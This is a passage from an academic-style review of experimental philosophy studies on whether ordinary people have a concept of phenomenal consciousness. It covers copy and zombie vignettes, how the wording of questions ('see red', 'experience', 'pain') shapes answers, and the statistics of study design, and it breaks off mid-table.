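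If participants had believed that the copy was perfect, their physical ratings should not have dropped. Forstmann and Burgmer therefore looked separately at the 29 people (about 30 per cent of the first sample) who gave both hamsters the same physical score. Among them, the mental rating dropped by only 1.15 points. If they rated Jimmy's mind about as highly as everyone else did (6.76), their average for Bert was roughly 5.6, well above the midpoint. So the people who seem to have accepted the match mostly thought, with some reservations, that the copy had a mind like the original's.

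It is unclear whether those reservations concerned feeling. The six mental items include fear, which philosophers usually take to be felt, but also memory and reacting to one's name, and the main analysis averages all six. A lower score for reacting to a name would mean that participants expected the copy to behave differently, and so had not accepted the match. That would be understandable, since Bert had only just received his name. To learn anything about the concept of feeling, we would need separate results for fear and for an unfelt state that does not depend on the past.

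Two later studies suggest that participants were thinking partly about whether the duplicate was still the original hamster. A machine destroyed Jimmy and rebuilt him elsewhere, either from new molecules or from his own, sent through a pipe. Ratings of his mental attributes averaged 5.30 with new molecules and 6.10 with the old ones. Both procedures arrange the same kinds of molecule in the same way, so the resulting hamsters are physically and functionally identical. Forstmann and Burgmer suggest that people see the mind as an essence attached to particular pieces of matter. A simpler possibility is that people are more confident that the hamster made of the old molecules is still Jimmy, and therefore that it really remembers Jimmy's sister.

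### Copying the participant

Sytsma and Snater (2021), in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will*, asked people to imagine a copy of themselves. Of 886 participants from more than 100 countries, 404 read about an exact physical copy and 482 about an android with a perfect computer simulation of their brain. They rated 25 statements about what the copy would be capable of, from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 7 ("agree strongly"). Sytsma and Snater's *Supplemental Materials* give an average for each statement, including these:

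| The copy would ... | Physical copy | Android |
|---|---|---|
| see colours | 5.66 | 5.61 |
| experience sights and sounds | 5.47 | 5.50 |
| understand English | 5.46 | 5.81 |
| think | 5.21 | 5.05 |
| be alive | 4.96 | 4.47 |
| feel pain when injured | 4.88 | 4.25 |
| have emotions | 4.79 | 4.40 |
| have dreams when asleep | 4.41 | 3.98 |
| have memories of past events | 4.39 | 4.78 |

Here the felt and unfelt states have separate results, which show no clear division between the two. For the physical copy, the highest of all 25 averages was for seeing colours and the lowest was for having memories. Experiencing sights and sounds came second highest, though it should have come near the bottom if people had doubted only that the copy would feel. After correction for the number of comparisons, the physical copy and the android differed reliably on only three statements: feeling pain, being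 alive and deserving human rights.

The study lacks a baseline. Participants didn't rate themselves or any other original, so we can't tell how far the 4.88 for pain falls short of what an ordinary human would get. They also didn't rate a plain physical attribute, such as having the same scar. The closest item was being alive. A molecule-for-molecule copy of a living person ought to be alive, yet this item scored only 4.96, almost the same as pain. Many participants apparently doubted that the procedure would work, or were just cautious about a strange story.

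The vignette also says that if people have any non-physical part, such as a soul or mind, the scientists could not copy it. This is fair to participants who believe in souls, and it clarifies what the machine does. But it also gives participants a reason to deny that the copy feels, which some might not have thought of themselves.

### Why people might mark down the copy

Participants could rate a copy's feelings lower for at least four reasons that don't require a concept of feeling separate from function. An experimenter can include an item to test each one.

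| Other explanation | Item that would test it |
|---|---|
| The machine makes mistakes | "The copy's brain cells have the same connections as the original's" |
| The copy has no soul | "The copy has a soul" and, separately, "Something without a soul could feel pain" |
| The copy has no past of its own | "If the copy burns its hand tomorrow, it will feel pain" |
| The copy is somebody else | "The copy owns the original's house" |

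Doubt about the machine is the best supported of these. Scars and limps are a fairly weak test of this doubt, because people may think a machine could copy a scar correctly but fail to copy something as delicate as a brain. The physical item should therefore be about as intricate as whatever people think feelings depend on.

Asking about the soul takes two items because people may not think that the soul is what feels. Hodge's *Are humans intuitive dualists?* points to growing evidence that people in the West don't intuitively equate the soul with the mind. Religious belief seems to play a small part, though. In an experiment by Fischer and Sytsma, described below, more religious participants were slightly less willing to say that a physical copy was conscious (a correlation of −.19).

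Someone who believes in souls might still have a concept of phenomenal consciousness. Suppose they say that the copy feels nothing because it has no soul. If they expect it to scream, limp and complain like anyone else, they are separating feeling from function. But if they expect it to lie motionless, they may think of the soul as whatever makes a body move, which is a functional idea. Experimenters should therefore ask what the copy would do before excluding answers that mention souls.

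Questions about the future help avoid problems with both memory and identity. Whether a burn would hurt Bert tomorrow doesn't depend on who he is, unlike whether he remembers Jimmy's sister. An experimenter could ask, about both the original and the copy, whether a burnt hand would blister, whether the burn would hurt, and whether the hand's owner would believe a sign saying that the stove was hot. If people rated the copy lower than the original only on whether the burn would hurt, belief in souls would be the only one of the four explanations in the table that fit easily.

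### The word "zombie"

Fischer and Sytsma (2021), in *Zombie Intuitions*, went further and tried to get people to imagine a copy that feels nothing. They suspected that people's intuitions about such a copy were partly due to philosophers' name for it, "zombie". They attribute this to what they call linguistic salience bias. When a word has one very common meaning and a related rare one, the common meaning brings its usual associations to mind even where the context rules them out. If the rare meaning shares some of those associations, readers have trouble suppressing the rest. For example, someone who hears that Fred is my "zombie twin" may still half expect Fred to attack people, even if they know the term means a perfectly normal-looking copy.

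Three studies of word use confirmed that "zombie" usually means the film monster. In a large collection of American English, the nouns most often found near "zombie" were "apocalypse" and "movie". A statistical model of word meanings placed it closest to "undead", "vampire" and "ghoul". Two coders sorted 500 random sentences. Of those they could classify, about 81 per cent referred to the monster, about 15 per cent to a listless or dull person, and 0.3 per cent to the philosophers' zombie. When 50 people wrote ten sentences each, the proportions were nearly the same.

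Four surveys examined what people associate with the word "zombie." In one, 79 people rated rotting bodies and attacking humans as highly typical of zombies. In two others, 97 and 91 people rated having conscious experiences as atypical of zombies and lacking them as typical. In the fourth, 213 people rated how plausible it was that various beings were conscious. Zombies scored well below the midpoint and, on most wordings, below robots and geraniums. Beings with bodies and behavior like ours scored very high. So in the philosophers' definition, the word "zombie" suggests that the being lacks consciousness, while the description of its body and behavior suggests that it is conscious.

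In the main experiment, people read about scientists who scan someone and build an exact physical copy. The copy will behave just like the original, but "all is dark inside". The story called the copy a "zombie" for half of the participants and a "duplicate" for the other half. Participants then rated statements about what the copy would be like. Among the 247 who passed the checks, the average rating for three statements attributing consciousness to the copy was 4.20 for the zombie and 5.02 for the duplicate, a medium-sized difference.

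Fischer and Sytsma then narrowed the sample to the 188 people who had agreed that, according to the story, the being had the same brain and did not behave differently. They counted anyone in this group who denied that it was conscious as having conceived of a philosophical zombie. These are the percentages who disagreed with each statement:

| The being would ... | "Zombie" | "Duplicate" |
|---|---|---|
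| be capable of conscious experiences | 32.3 | 20.0 |
| have an inner mental life, with feelings and emotions | 39.8 | 20.0 |
| be sentient and experience its surroundings | 31.2 | 15.8 |
| be such that there is something it would feel like to be it | 31.2 | 22.1 |

The difference was significant for the first three statements but not for the last, which many participants seem not to have understood. The p-value of .04 for conscious experiences comes from a one-sided test; a two-sided test gives .08. Fischer and Sytsma conclude that the bias accounts for up to half of the apparent conceivability of zombies, and that most lay people cannot conceive of them when the story uses a neutral word.

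### What the duplicate story asked people to imagine

The effect of the word "zombie" is convincing but unsurprising. Chalmers points out that a philosophical zombie lacks consciousness by definition, so asking whether it is conscious is like asking whether a non-conscious duplicate is conscious. He adds that philosophers had made the same argument for years with other labels, such as "absent qualia" and "imitation man", and that it seemed no less effective.

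The more important result, that only 15 to 20 per cent denied consciousness to the "duplicate", depends on how participants understood the phrase "all is dark inside". Liu (2022), in *All is Dark Inside*, objects that nothing in the story tells readers the metaphor is about experience, and that "dark" can also mean sinister, gloomy or mysterious. Fischer and Sytsma's own survey supports this. People thought it fairly plausible that beings in which "everything is dark inside" were conscious, presumably because they took the phrase to mean something like having bad thoughts. Participants who ignored the metaphor, or thought the duplicate was depressed, were answering the simpler question of whether an exact copy would be conscious, and Chalmers would also say yes to that.

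Fischer and Sytsma were indirect because, if the story says outright that the copy has no experiences, participants can deny that it is conscious by matching the words, without trying to reconcile this with its normal brain and behaviour. Liu suggests saying that the copy's mind is as if "the lights are on but nobody is home", and checking afterwards what participants took this to mean. The check is a good idea, but the phrase is a problem because, as Liu admits, it usually describes someone stupid or absent-minded.

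Literal wording may not get more participants to conceive of zombies anyway. Peressini asked undergraduates whether there could be a person physically and behaviourally identical to them but with no inner experience. Fischer and Sytsma report that only 8 and 12 per cent accepted this and a similar scenario. But "could there be" is ambiguous. People may have meant that it would never happen, as they might say of a flying pig, and still have understood the idea.

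Frankish (2022), in *Zombies, duplicates, and theories of consciousness*, argues that the neutral word may also bias readers. To conceive of a zombie, we must imagine a "bare" duplicate, which shares our physical properties and nothing else. Readers may instead imagine a "rich" one, which also has whatever normally comes with those properties under the laws of nature. They would then attribute consciousness to the duplicate for the same reason they would expect a duplicate fire to burn. An experimenter could test this by telling some participants to suppose that the laws of nature are different where the copy is made.

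In a preliminary study, Fischer and Sytsma told 58 people that a duplicate "lacks conscious experiences" and asked them directly whether the story was contradictory and whether it was conceivable that such duplicates might exist one day. People should rarely agree with both, but the two answers were practically uncorrelated (r = −.04), and a quarter of participants were neutral on both. Fischer and Sytsma concluded that lay people can't handle the notions of contradiction and conceivability. But the wording of the second question may partly explain the result, since it sounds like a question about future technology. Someone could find the story coherent and still doubt that anyone will ever build such a duplicate.

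### Dennett's objection

A participant who says that they can imagine a zombie may also be mistaken. Daniel Dennett argued in 1995 that philosophers who claim to conceive of zombies underestimate the task and "end up imagining something that violates their own definition". Someone might, for example, picture a person who acts mechanically and looks slightly vacant, and forget that a zombie would also laugh at jokes, lie awake worrying and write books about its inner life.

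Fischer and Sytsma found some evidence of this. People who read about a "zombie" were more inclined than those who read about a "duplicate" to agree that it would have a rotting body and eat humans, even though the story said it would behave like the original and they had passed a check on that point. They were not significantly more inclined to say it would move slowly and have a lifeless face. The philosophers Dennett criticises know the definition much better, but Fischer and Sytsma think the word can mislead them too. They apply this concern to a survey published in 2014, in which about 60 per cent of professional philosophers called zombies conceivable and 16 per cent called them inconceivable.

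Defenders of conceivability can reply that nobody imagines anything down to every neuron. If that disqualifies people who say the copy might feel nothing, it should also disqualify people who say it must feel something. Defenders can also add as much detail as Dennett likes, imagining a neighbour who tells jokes, worries and writes about her inner life, and then suppose that she feels none of it. This step changes nothing physical, so it can contradict the description only if feeling is itself physical or functional, which is what the two sides disagree about. Dennett would say that it is, and that anyone who really grasped all the detail would see this. Physicalists have a matching argument from "shombies", physical duplicates of us that are conscious just as we are. Cortesi, in *The Conceivability Wars*, describes the result as a stalemate.

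The experiment does not have to settle whether zombies are possible, or even fully imaginable. That question is separate from whether a participant understands "just like her, but nothing is felt" as a coherent description. Dennett's objection still matters for interpreting the answers, because someone who pictures a clumsy or vacant copy can deny that it is conscious using a purely functional concept. So "yes, I can imagine that" is weak evidence of a phenomenal concept until the participant has said what the imagined being would do if it burnt its hand or heard a good joke.

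### When participants don't accept the story

Many participants don't accept that the copy matches the original, even when the story firmly says it does. In the hamster studies, some children said that the machine had failed, and some adults rated the copy's body lower. Of Fischer and Sytsma's participants who passed an attention check, nearly half failed at least one of two questions about whether the copy had the same brain and behaved the same. Some of these people were surely careless, but others may have been correcting a story that made no sense to them.

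Fischer and Sytsma explain why a zombie story invites this. People infer consciousness from a normal body and normal behaviour, so when they read that there is no consciousness, they infer that something about the body or behaviour must be different. The clearer it is in the story that the copy feels nothing, the fewer people may believe that it is otherwise the same. Excluding everyone who fails the checks doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can leave an unusual group. Also, Fischer and Sytsma asked in their checks what was true "according to the story", which participants can answer correctly without believing it. As with the two Davids, it is better to ask what the copy would do.

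The people who do accept the match deserve more attention. Fischer and Sytsma treat the 15 to 20 per cent who denied consciousness to the duplicate as a minority whose judgement the majority outweighs. That may be reasonable for deciding whether zombies are conceivable, but these participants seem to have used a concept of feeling apart from function, which matters if the question is whether ordinary people have one. There were only 15 to 19 of them on each statement, and some may have answered carelessly, so it would have been useful to ask them to explain their answers.

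An experimenter could also tell participants that a copy feels nothing and ask whether it can still be happy. In the story, the copy of a woman who has just won a prize smiles, phones her friends and can't stop talking about it, but none of this feels like anything to the copy. Participants then say whether the copy is happy and whether it knows that it has won. Those whose concept of happiness requires feeling should say that it knows but isn't happy. Those with a functional concept should say that it is happy, or object that the story contradicts itself. Happiness is again a safer choice than pain, because people may locate pain in an injured hand.

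The question about knowledge helps identify participants who are only matching words. A participant who has merely noticed that the copy is missing something, and so denies it every mental state, will also say that it doesn't know about the prize. But the test still relies on participants understanding "none of this feels like anything" as the experimenter intends. Someone without a concept of phenomenal consciousness might deny that the woman's copy is happy because they think it is numb or putting on an act.

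## Wording the question so that it asks about feeling

Even if participants believe everything in the story and the two entities are perfectly matched, the experiment fails if participants take the question to be about something other than feeling. Researchers who study the ordinary concept of knowledge can ask whether somebody knows something, because everyone uses the word "know". English has no such word for phenomenal consciousness, which Reuter calls the problem of the missing folk term.

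Part of the reason is that people mostly talk about fairly specific things. In a corpus of about a billion words of American English, Reuter counted 216,362 uses of "table" and 21,916 of "furniture", and 36,471 of "anger" and 16,582 of "emotion", though "animal" was more common than "horse" or "cat". Consciousness is an even more general category than emotion, since it covers emotions, bodily sensations and perceptions. The word "consciousness" had 21,011 uses, more than "emotion", but roughly 13,000 of them came from academic articles and scientific blogs.

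Children rarely use words like "conscious". In a database of conversations between young people and their caregivers, Reuter found that children used "hurt" 4,348 times, "angry" 718 times and "itch" 43 times. One nine-year-old used "conscious" while reading a story in which a dog checks on a sick rabbit.

People may have the concept of phenomenal consciousness even though they have no everyday word for it. English has no everyday word that distinguishes a mother's mother from a father's mother, yet people easily tell the two apart. But without an everyday word for phenomenal consciousness, experimenters have to ask about feeling with words that people normally use for other purposes.

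| Word in the question | What a participant may take it to mean |
|---|---|
| "conscious" | awake and responsive |
| "experience" | know-how, or going through an event |
| "feel" | touch, or hold an opinion |
| "see" | detect by sight, or understand |
| "pain" | a condition of an injured body part |

Reuter thinks "feeling" is the most promising of the general words, but people don't normally say that they feel a colour or a sound. The philosophers' phrase "what it is like" is also hard to use. Sytsma and Fischer, in *‘Experience’, Ordinary and Philosophical*, discuss the philosopher Peter Hacker's view that questions using it ask for a person's reaction, such as whether something was pleasant. If you ask people what it was like to see a red box, they may well say it was boring.

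### What people mean by "experience"

Philosophers often treat "experience" as the plain English word for phenomenal consciousness. To check this, Sytsma and Fischer took random samples of "experience" and "experiences" from non-academic writing and speech, academic writing and philosophy journals, about 100 of each word from each source. Both researchers classified every use and agreed on the main category 93 per cent of the time.

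After discussing their disagreements, they classified only 3 of 98 non-academic uses of "experience" and 2 of 97 uses of "experiences" as referring to mental states or episodes. Even these five came from rather academic contexts, such as a quotation from a psychoanalyst. The other uses mostly meant an event that affected somebody, or knowledge or skill, as when someone works for a couple of years "to get experience". In articles on the philosophy of mind, by contrast, 19 of 29 uses of "experience" and 37 of 43 uses of "experiences" referred to mental states.

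Sytsma and Fischer take this as a reason to doubt that ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness. They rely on the assumption, which they attribute to their opponents, that people would have an everyday word for such an obvious feature of their own minds. Chalmers replies that words and concepts rarely correspond one to one, and that most words in this area have several meanings.

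Experimenters usually need "experience" as a verb, but the study has much less evidence on the verb, which made up only 12 of the non-academic uses. Three of those uses concerned mental states, and the rest meant roughly "undergo" or "run into". One dictionary gives an example in which Holland experiences cold. A participant could agree that a robot experienced red in the same sense that a bridge experiences high winds.

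### Did the robot see red or just detect it?

The best-known dispute about wording concerns the robot Jimmy. Lay participants said that Jimmy saw red but did not feel pain, while philosophers tended to deny both. According to the ambiguity objection, "see red" has two meanings. In the informational sense, a system sees red if it uses visual information to tell red things from others. People use this sense when they complain that a security camera can't see the number plates. In the phenomenal sense, a system must also have a visual experience of red. If lay participants understood the question in the informational sense and philosophers in the phenomenal sense, they could have given different answers while having the same concepts.

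An obvious way to test this is to change the verb. *No Problem* (Sytsma and Ozdemir, 2019) repeated the experiment in a cross-cultural study and added questions about whether the agent experienced red or pain. Lay participants still tended to say that the robot experienced red but not pain. Reuter reports that the average rating for "experience red" did not differ significantly from the average for the original wording. Chalmers said he was surprised that the two phrases were so similar.

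So the answers did not depend on a peculiarity of the verb "see". But this is a good reply to the objection only if participants took "experience" in the phenomenal sense, and Sytsma and Fischer's own results suggest that ordinary people rarely use it that way. Sytsma can't easily maintain this and also use "experience red" to show that people were thinking about felt states. If the corpus study is right, participants may have understood both wordings as informational questions.

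Sytsma also replies by pointing to what participants wrote when he and Machery asked them to explain their ratings. If many had said that Jimmy saw red only to acknowledge that it had processed information about the colour, many should have said so in their explanations, and they did not. The rating scale also let them express partial agreement. This is useful evidence, but people who took "see" in the informational sense would have had no reason to mention it, just as few people who say that a camera sees a number plate would add that they don't mean it has visual experiences.

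Lay participants also disagreed more about the robot (standard deviation 1.85) than about the student (1.25). If nearly all of them had understood "saw red" in the informational sense, they should have agreed about the robot roughly as much as they did about the student, since both moved the right box. So it is unlikely that everyone took the question in that sense and thought the answer was obvious.

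A mixture of readings could still explain the result. Let w be the share of lay participants who took the question in the informational sense, and suppose they rated the robot just as others rated the student (average 5.98, standard deviation 1.25). Suppose the rest took it in the phenomenal sense and rated the robot's seeing red as others rated its feeling pain (2.54 and 1.99). To get the actual average of 5.15, we need

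5.98w + 2.54(1 − w) = 5.15, so w ≈ 0.76

The variance of the mixture is the average variance within the two groups plus the variance due to the distance between them:

0.76 × 1.25² + 0.24 × 1.99² + 0.76 × 0.24 × (5.98 − 2.54)² ≈ 4.3

This gives a standard deviation of about 2.07, close enough to 1.85 that chance could explain the difference in a group of this size. The data therefore fit the explanation that about three quarters of lay participants took the question in the informational sense, but they fit equally well with everyone understanding it the same way and disagreeing about robots. A graph of the individual ratings would distinguish these explanations better than the average and standard deviation do, because two readings should produce one cluster near the top of the scale and another near the bottom.

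Sytsma also denies that "see red" has two readings for most people. If they think of red as a quality of the box, as the naive account holds, they have no separate quality of experience in mind that the phenomenal reading could refer to. The evidence that people think of colours this way is mixed. Reuter describes a study by Jonathan Cohen and Shaun Nichols in which a human calls a ripe tomato red and an alien calls it green. Only 47 per cent of participants said that one was right and the other wrong, and the rest said there was no fact of the matter. Other researchers criticised the method and found that 72.3 per cent of participants treated colours as belonging to objects. If Sytsma is right, the question about seeing red is a poor way to find out whether people have a phenomenal concept, because it directs their attention to the box.

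### Offering "detected" as well as "saw"

The tick-list experiment by Fiala, Arico and Nichols gave participants other ways to describe what the robot did. Sytsma's four follow-up studies show how much the result can depend on small details.

| Study | What changed from the study before | Ticked that the robot "saw" |
|---|---|---|
| Fiala, Arico and Nichols | | 28% (7 of 25) |
| Sytsma's first | new lay sample, revised story, blue box | 42% (21 of 50) |
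| Sytsma's second | every statement mentions "the blue box" | about 55% |
| Sytsma's third | "saw" moves to first place, "detected" to fourth | between 55% and 69% |
| Sytsma's fourth | "detected" is no longer an option | 69% (44 of 64) |

(Some of these figures follow from the chi-square values that Sytsma gives.)

Sytsma takes the steady rise as evidence that the format of the original list had lowered the robot's figure. But the first step, from 28 to 42 per cent, changed several things at once and could easily be due to chance (p = .18, one-tailed). The second step, from 42 to 55 per cent, isolates the form of the sentence, because only the words "the blue box" were new, but the increase is only about 1.3 standard errors. The significant increase Sytsma reports (p = .025, one-tailed) comes from comparing the 55 per cent with the original 28 per cent, which combines the effect of the sentence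 form with those of a new sample and a revised story.

Sytsma's third study isolates the order of the options, and the fourth isolates the presence of "detected". From the first of these studies to the last, the robot's figure rose by 27 percentage points, or about 2.9 standard errors, so the changes probably had some combined effect, but it is unclear how much each contributed. To find out, an experimenter should have randomly assigned people to lists that covered every combination of the three changes.

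It is also unclear which side the last change supports. If people say that the robot "saw" the colour only because they have no better word, as Fiala, Arico and Nichols thought, removing "detected" from the list should make more people tick "saw". Sytsma can answer that "located" and "identified" were still on the list, and that more than half of participants had ticked "saw" even when "detected" was an option. This is a fair answer, although "detected" is closer in meaning to "saw" than "located" is.

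Both sides focused mainly on whether most people would say the robot saw the box, but for a matched pair, the difference between the robot and the student matters more. It was 29 percentage points in the original experiment and 25.5 in Sytsma's first study, where it was about 2.4 standard errors. The new sample and story raised the percentages for both the robot and the student but left the difference almost unchanged. An experimenter should compare this difference with the one for "identified" to find out whether it has anything to do with feeling. If people are also less willing to say the robot identified the box, they may simply doubt that it is as capable as the student.

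### Teaching people what an experiencer is

Experimenters could avoid the ambiguity of everyday words by explaining what they mean. Peressini argues that a question about whether a robot sees red may make sense only to someone who already thinks robots can have experiences. His experiments therefore distinguish whether something can have experiences at all from whether a particular state is an experience.

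Participants first read a short explanation, which Wyrwa quotes. It describes people as having an "inner life", made up of what they are sensing, thinking and feeling at any moment. According to the explanation, thermostats, burglar alarms and bread machines have no inner life, although they monitor their surroundings and do things at the right time. It adds that there is something it is like to be a person, but not to be a bread machine. Peressini concluded that lay people have a conception of felt qualities, but that it differs from the philosophers' conception because lay people think of these qualities as physical.

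Wyrwa objects that the study measured how people use a concept they have just learned. The explanation gives them both the category and the most important contrast, since the bread machine responds correctly and feels nothing. A participant who had never separated feeling from function could learn from this that the experimenter does, and answer accordingly. Sytsma (2018) replies to Peressini in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*, arguing that the new data do not undermine Sytsma and Machery's original conclusion.

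Wyrwa's objection is right about what the experiment can show directly, but how easily people learn something can be evidence of what they already know. If they can apply the distinction to unfamiliar cases after reading a single paragraph, they may be learning a new name for an idea they already had. To test this, an experimenter could use the same number of examples to teach another group an equally unfamiliar distinction, such as whether a machine stores its own past states, and compare how accurately the two groups sort new cases. If the group taught about experiencers did much better, that would be some evidence that people had the concept beforehand.

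Peressini's explanation may also be useful for calibration. Lay people who had read one paragraph would have had much less time than philosophers to pick up opinions about robots along with the concept. Experimenters could give the explanation to half of the participants and compare the two groups' answers. If the groups answered alike, the paragraph might have been unnecessary or might have had no effect. Experimenters would need to check that the people who read it could apply the concept to a few easy cases.

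### The trouble with "pain"

"Pain" has the advantage over these words that everybody uses it, but people don't always take it to mean a feeling. Most participants in the wounded soldier study rejected philosophers' usual assumption that a pain and the feeling of pain are the same thing. Reuter and Sytsma report 17 studies in which English speakers mostly accepted that a pain can go unfelt.

People also seem to accept the reverse case, in which someone feels a pain that isn't there. In another study that Reuter describes, Jenny takes an antidepressant, and later it suddenly feels as if there is a pain in her ankle. 65 per cent of participants said yes when asked whether she might merely have hallucinated the pain. If a pain is a condition of the ankle, she could hallucinate it just as she could hallucinate a spider there. Kim, Poth and colleagues, in *Where Is Your Pain?*, also describe growing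 evidence that English speakers treat pains as states of the body, and compare Americans with South Koreans. According to Reuter, the two groups did not differ in any major way.

One weakness of the soldier study is that participants had only two statements to choose from. Someone who thought "no pain" was an odd description of a seriously injured man could choose the other statement without having a settled view about unfelt pain. Tim Salomons and colleagues also found that people's answers depend strongly on context. Emma Borg and colleagues suggest that the everyday concept of pain has several strands, and Michelle Liu suggests that the word "pain" has several related senses. On either view, people might think of damage when asked about an injured soldier and of suffering when asked about a patient with a headache.

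These critics don't defend the standard philosophical view or the use of "pain" as an unambiguous word for a feeling. Whichever of them is right, someone who denies that a robot felt pain may only be thinking that a metal arm can't have pain in it.

The wording of the Jenny story suggests a partial solution. "It felt to Jimmy as if his arm hurt" describes how things seem to the robot and doesn't require any pain to be in the arm. But people also use "it feels as if" for guesses, as in "it feels as if he's avoiding me". The experimenter therefore also needs a sentence about belief, such as "Jimmy believed that his arm was damaged", to find out whether participants treat the two differently.

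Adding "feel" can also change the meaning of a sentence in ways the experimenter did not intend. In a study of everyday language, Reuter found that people tend to say they "feel" a mild pain but "have" an intense one. A participant might therefore take "David feels pain" to describe a weaker pain than "David has a pain", and be more willing to accept the sentence for that reason. Specifying the same intensity of pain in both sentences reduces this problem.

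Asking about happiness also requires care, although it seemed a safer choice because people don't locate happiness in an injured hand. Reuter describes a study in which most participants called someone happy if and only if the person felt good most of the time, so the ordinary concept of happiness seems to depend heavily on feeling. But other studies found that judgements of someone's happiness also depend on how morally that person lives. Participants who suspect that a robot is cold or dangerous might rate it as less happy for moral reasons. Both members of the pair should therefore be equally decent, and the good news that makes them happy should be equally innocent.

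### Rules for writing the questions

Experimenters should change only the words they are testing. They should use the same sentences for both entities and pair each sentence about feeling with one that is as similar as possible. If David "feels upset about the ruling" in one sentence, he should be "upset about the ruling" in the other, not just "upset". Knobe and Prinz's sentences about corporations did not follow this rule. Since "David is upset" may already suggest a feeling, experimenters also need a sentence that clearly leaves feeling out, such as "David acted upset about the ruling".

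Participants should first be asked whether the robot could tell the red box from the others. Those who agree no longer need to say that it "saw" red to make that point. As with the questions about abilities, separate ratings in random order work better than a tick-list. Anyone who agreed that the robot saw red can then be asked what they meant, for example that it could pick out the red box, that the box looked some way to it, or both. This question should come last because, like Peressini's paragraph, it may teach participants the distinction.

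*Asking about many states.* Wyrwa points out that seeing red and feeling pain, besides being felt, both happen automatically and can provide information that helps us survive. The more varied the felt states in an experiment, the fewer such similarities remain to explain why participants treat them alike. Wyrwa sorted the states that 16 papers had tested into bodily, emotional, perceptual, imaginative and other states, such as thoughts and the sense of self. No paper covered more than three of the five kinds, and none covered the last. An experimenter might ask about pain, boredom, the taste of coffee and having a tune in one's head, along with states that need not be felt, such as knowing a phone number.

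*Ordinary readers may understand a description differently from philosophers.* Wyrwa's example is the sentence "when you hear your favorite music, its melody makes you feel joy". A philosopher may read it as describing how hearing the music feels, but it could also suggest a faster heartbeat and a tapping foot. Asking a few lay people to paraphrase each sentence before the experiment would reveal some of these misunderstandings.

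A question can direct attention inward by asking about dreams or mental images. When people think about seeing a red box, they may think mostly about the box, but dreams and mental images have no such object to distract them. Reuter notes that in several studies people grouped dreaming and vivid imagining with other felt states, although they grouped seeing colours and hearing sounds with states such as thinking.

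But questions about dreams can bring in assumptions about function, since people may think robots don't sleep. A question about an after-image avoids this problem. In the story, David stares at a red box for a minute, then turns to a white wall and reports a greenish patch there for a few seconds. He knows the wall is white. The experimenter can describe a David with a processor in the same words, and ask whether each David reported a green patch and whether each saw one. Nothing in the room is green, so participants can't answer by thinking about the colour of an object.

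However, some people may think that nobody can see a patch that isn't there. Philosophers similarly dispute whether Macbeth sees a dagger when he hallucinates one. Sant'Anna and Dranseika (2022), in *Does Macbeth See a Dagger?*, offer evidence that ordinary speakers use "see" whether or not the object exists, contrary to an earlier study. An experimenter can avoid the dispute by also asking whether there seemed to David to be a green patch on the wall. If many participants say no even for the David with a human brain, the question needs rewriting before anyone uses it to compare the two Davids.

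## Analysing the answers and deciding what they show

The experimenter has to decide how to analyse the answers, preferably before collecting any. In an invented example, 200 people read about David, who burns his hand. For half of them David is a person, and for the other half he is a robot that the story describes as functionally equivalent to a person. Half of each group rate from 0 to 10 whether David felt pain, and the rest rate whether he detected that his hand was damaged. This gives four groups, or cells, of 50 people, and the ratings in each cell have a standard deviation of 1.8.

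| Average rating (invented) | Person | Robot | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| David felt pain | 6.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| David detected the damage | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |

The interaction is the difference between the two falls:

(6.5 − 3.0) − (6.5 − 5.5) = 2.5

Each of the four averages adds 1.8²/50 to the variance, so the standard error is √(4 × 1.8²/50), or about 0.51. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 3.5. People are therefore more reluctant to say that the robot felt pain than that it detected damage. As with Huebner's four Davids, a significant fall for pain and a non-significant fall for detection would not have been enough to show this.

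The damage question shows how much of the drop in pain ratings might come from a general doubt about the robot. People rated the robot a point lower than a person even at noticing a burn, which the story said it could do equally well. Subtracting that point from the drop corrects for the doubt if it lowers both ratings equally. But if people think that feeling pain takes more abilities than detecting damage, the same doubt will lower the pain rating more, and the remaining 2.5-point drop will partly reflect doubt about the robot's functional abilities.

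Some interactions are only a product of the rating scale, because participants may not treat the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. That is unlikely here. The person scored 6.5 on both questions, so the robot's pain rating is further from the person's than its detection rating is, however the steps are spaced. This would be a much more serious worry if the person had scored 9 for pain and 6 for detection.

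### Showing that the pair matches

Suppose the experimenter ran a pilot in which 50 people rated the person's abilities and another 50 rated the robot's. The averages differed by 0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.36. The difference is far from significant (p = .58), so many researchers would report that the two entities matched.

An equivalence test gives a different answer. Say that the experimenter has decided beforehand that a gap of up to 0.5 points in either direction would be harmless. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, which amounts to checking whether the 90 per cent interval lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5:

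0.2 ± 1.645 × 0.36 = −0.39 to 0.79

The pair fails because the true gap could well be as large as 0.79. No result could have passed with 50 people per group, since the interval is almost 1.2 points wide and the permitted range is 1 point wide. With 300 per group, the standard error falls to about 0.15, and the same observed gap of 0.2 gives an interval from −0.04 to 0.44, which passes. If the true gap were zero, a pilot of that size would pass about nine times in ten.

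The choice of 0.5 also needs a justification. It depends on how much a gap in perceived ability could change the pain ratings, which the experimenter can measure by comparing stories in which David is always human but his abilities differ. One version might say that he has forgotten the burn by the evening, and another that he remembers it for weeks. If a one-point change in his perceived abilities shifts his pain rating by about one point, a half-point gap between person and robot could explain only about half a point of the 3.5-point fall. This avoids the problem with adjusting the results afterwards, because the experimenter changes how David functions without changing what he is made of.

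### When an average describes nobody

The robot's average of 3.0 for pain could come from 50 people who all doubt to some degree that it felt pain. It could also come from 42 people who average 2.3 and eight who answer as if David were human and average 6.5. If the standard deviation within each of these two groups were about 0.95, the overall average would still be 3.0 and the overall standard deviation would still be 1.8.

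This matters because it is individuals who have or lack a concept. The eight people who rated the robot like a person may lack a phenomenal concept, or they may have one and believe that the robot feels. The average doesn't describe them in either case, so the experimenter should publish the distribution of ratings in each cell as well as the averages.

Even a full distribution of answers doesn't show which individuals would judge the person and the robot differently, because each participant judged only one of them. Letting everybody judge both would show this, but it would also reveal what the experiment is about. People who see both stories may look for a difference because they assume the experimenter wants one. A compromise is to analyse everybody's answers to the first story as the main experiment and use their answers to the second only to find out how individuals differ.

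### Four patterns of answers

Even a well-matched pair leaves several explanations for each pattern of answers.

| Pattern | Explanations left standing |
|---|---|
| People deny feelings only to the robot | They have a phenomenal concept; they infer a difference in function; they think of pain as a bodily condition; they are repeating that robots can't feel |
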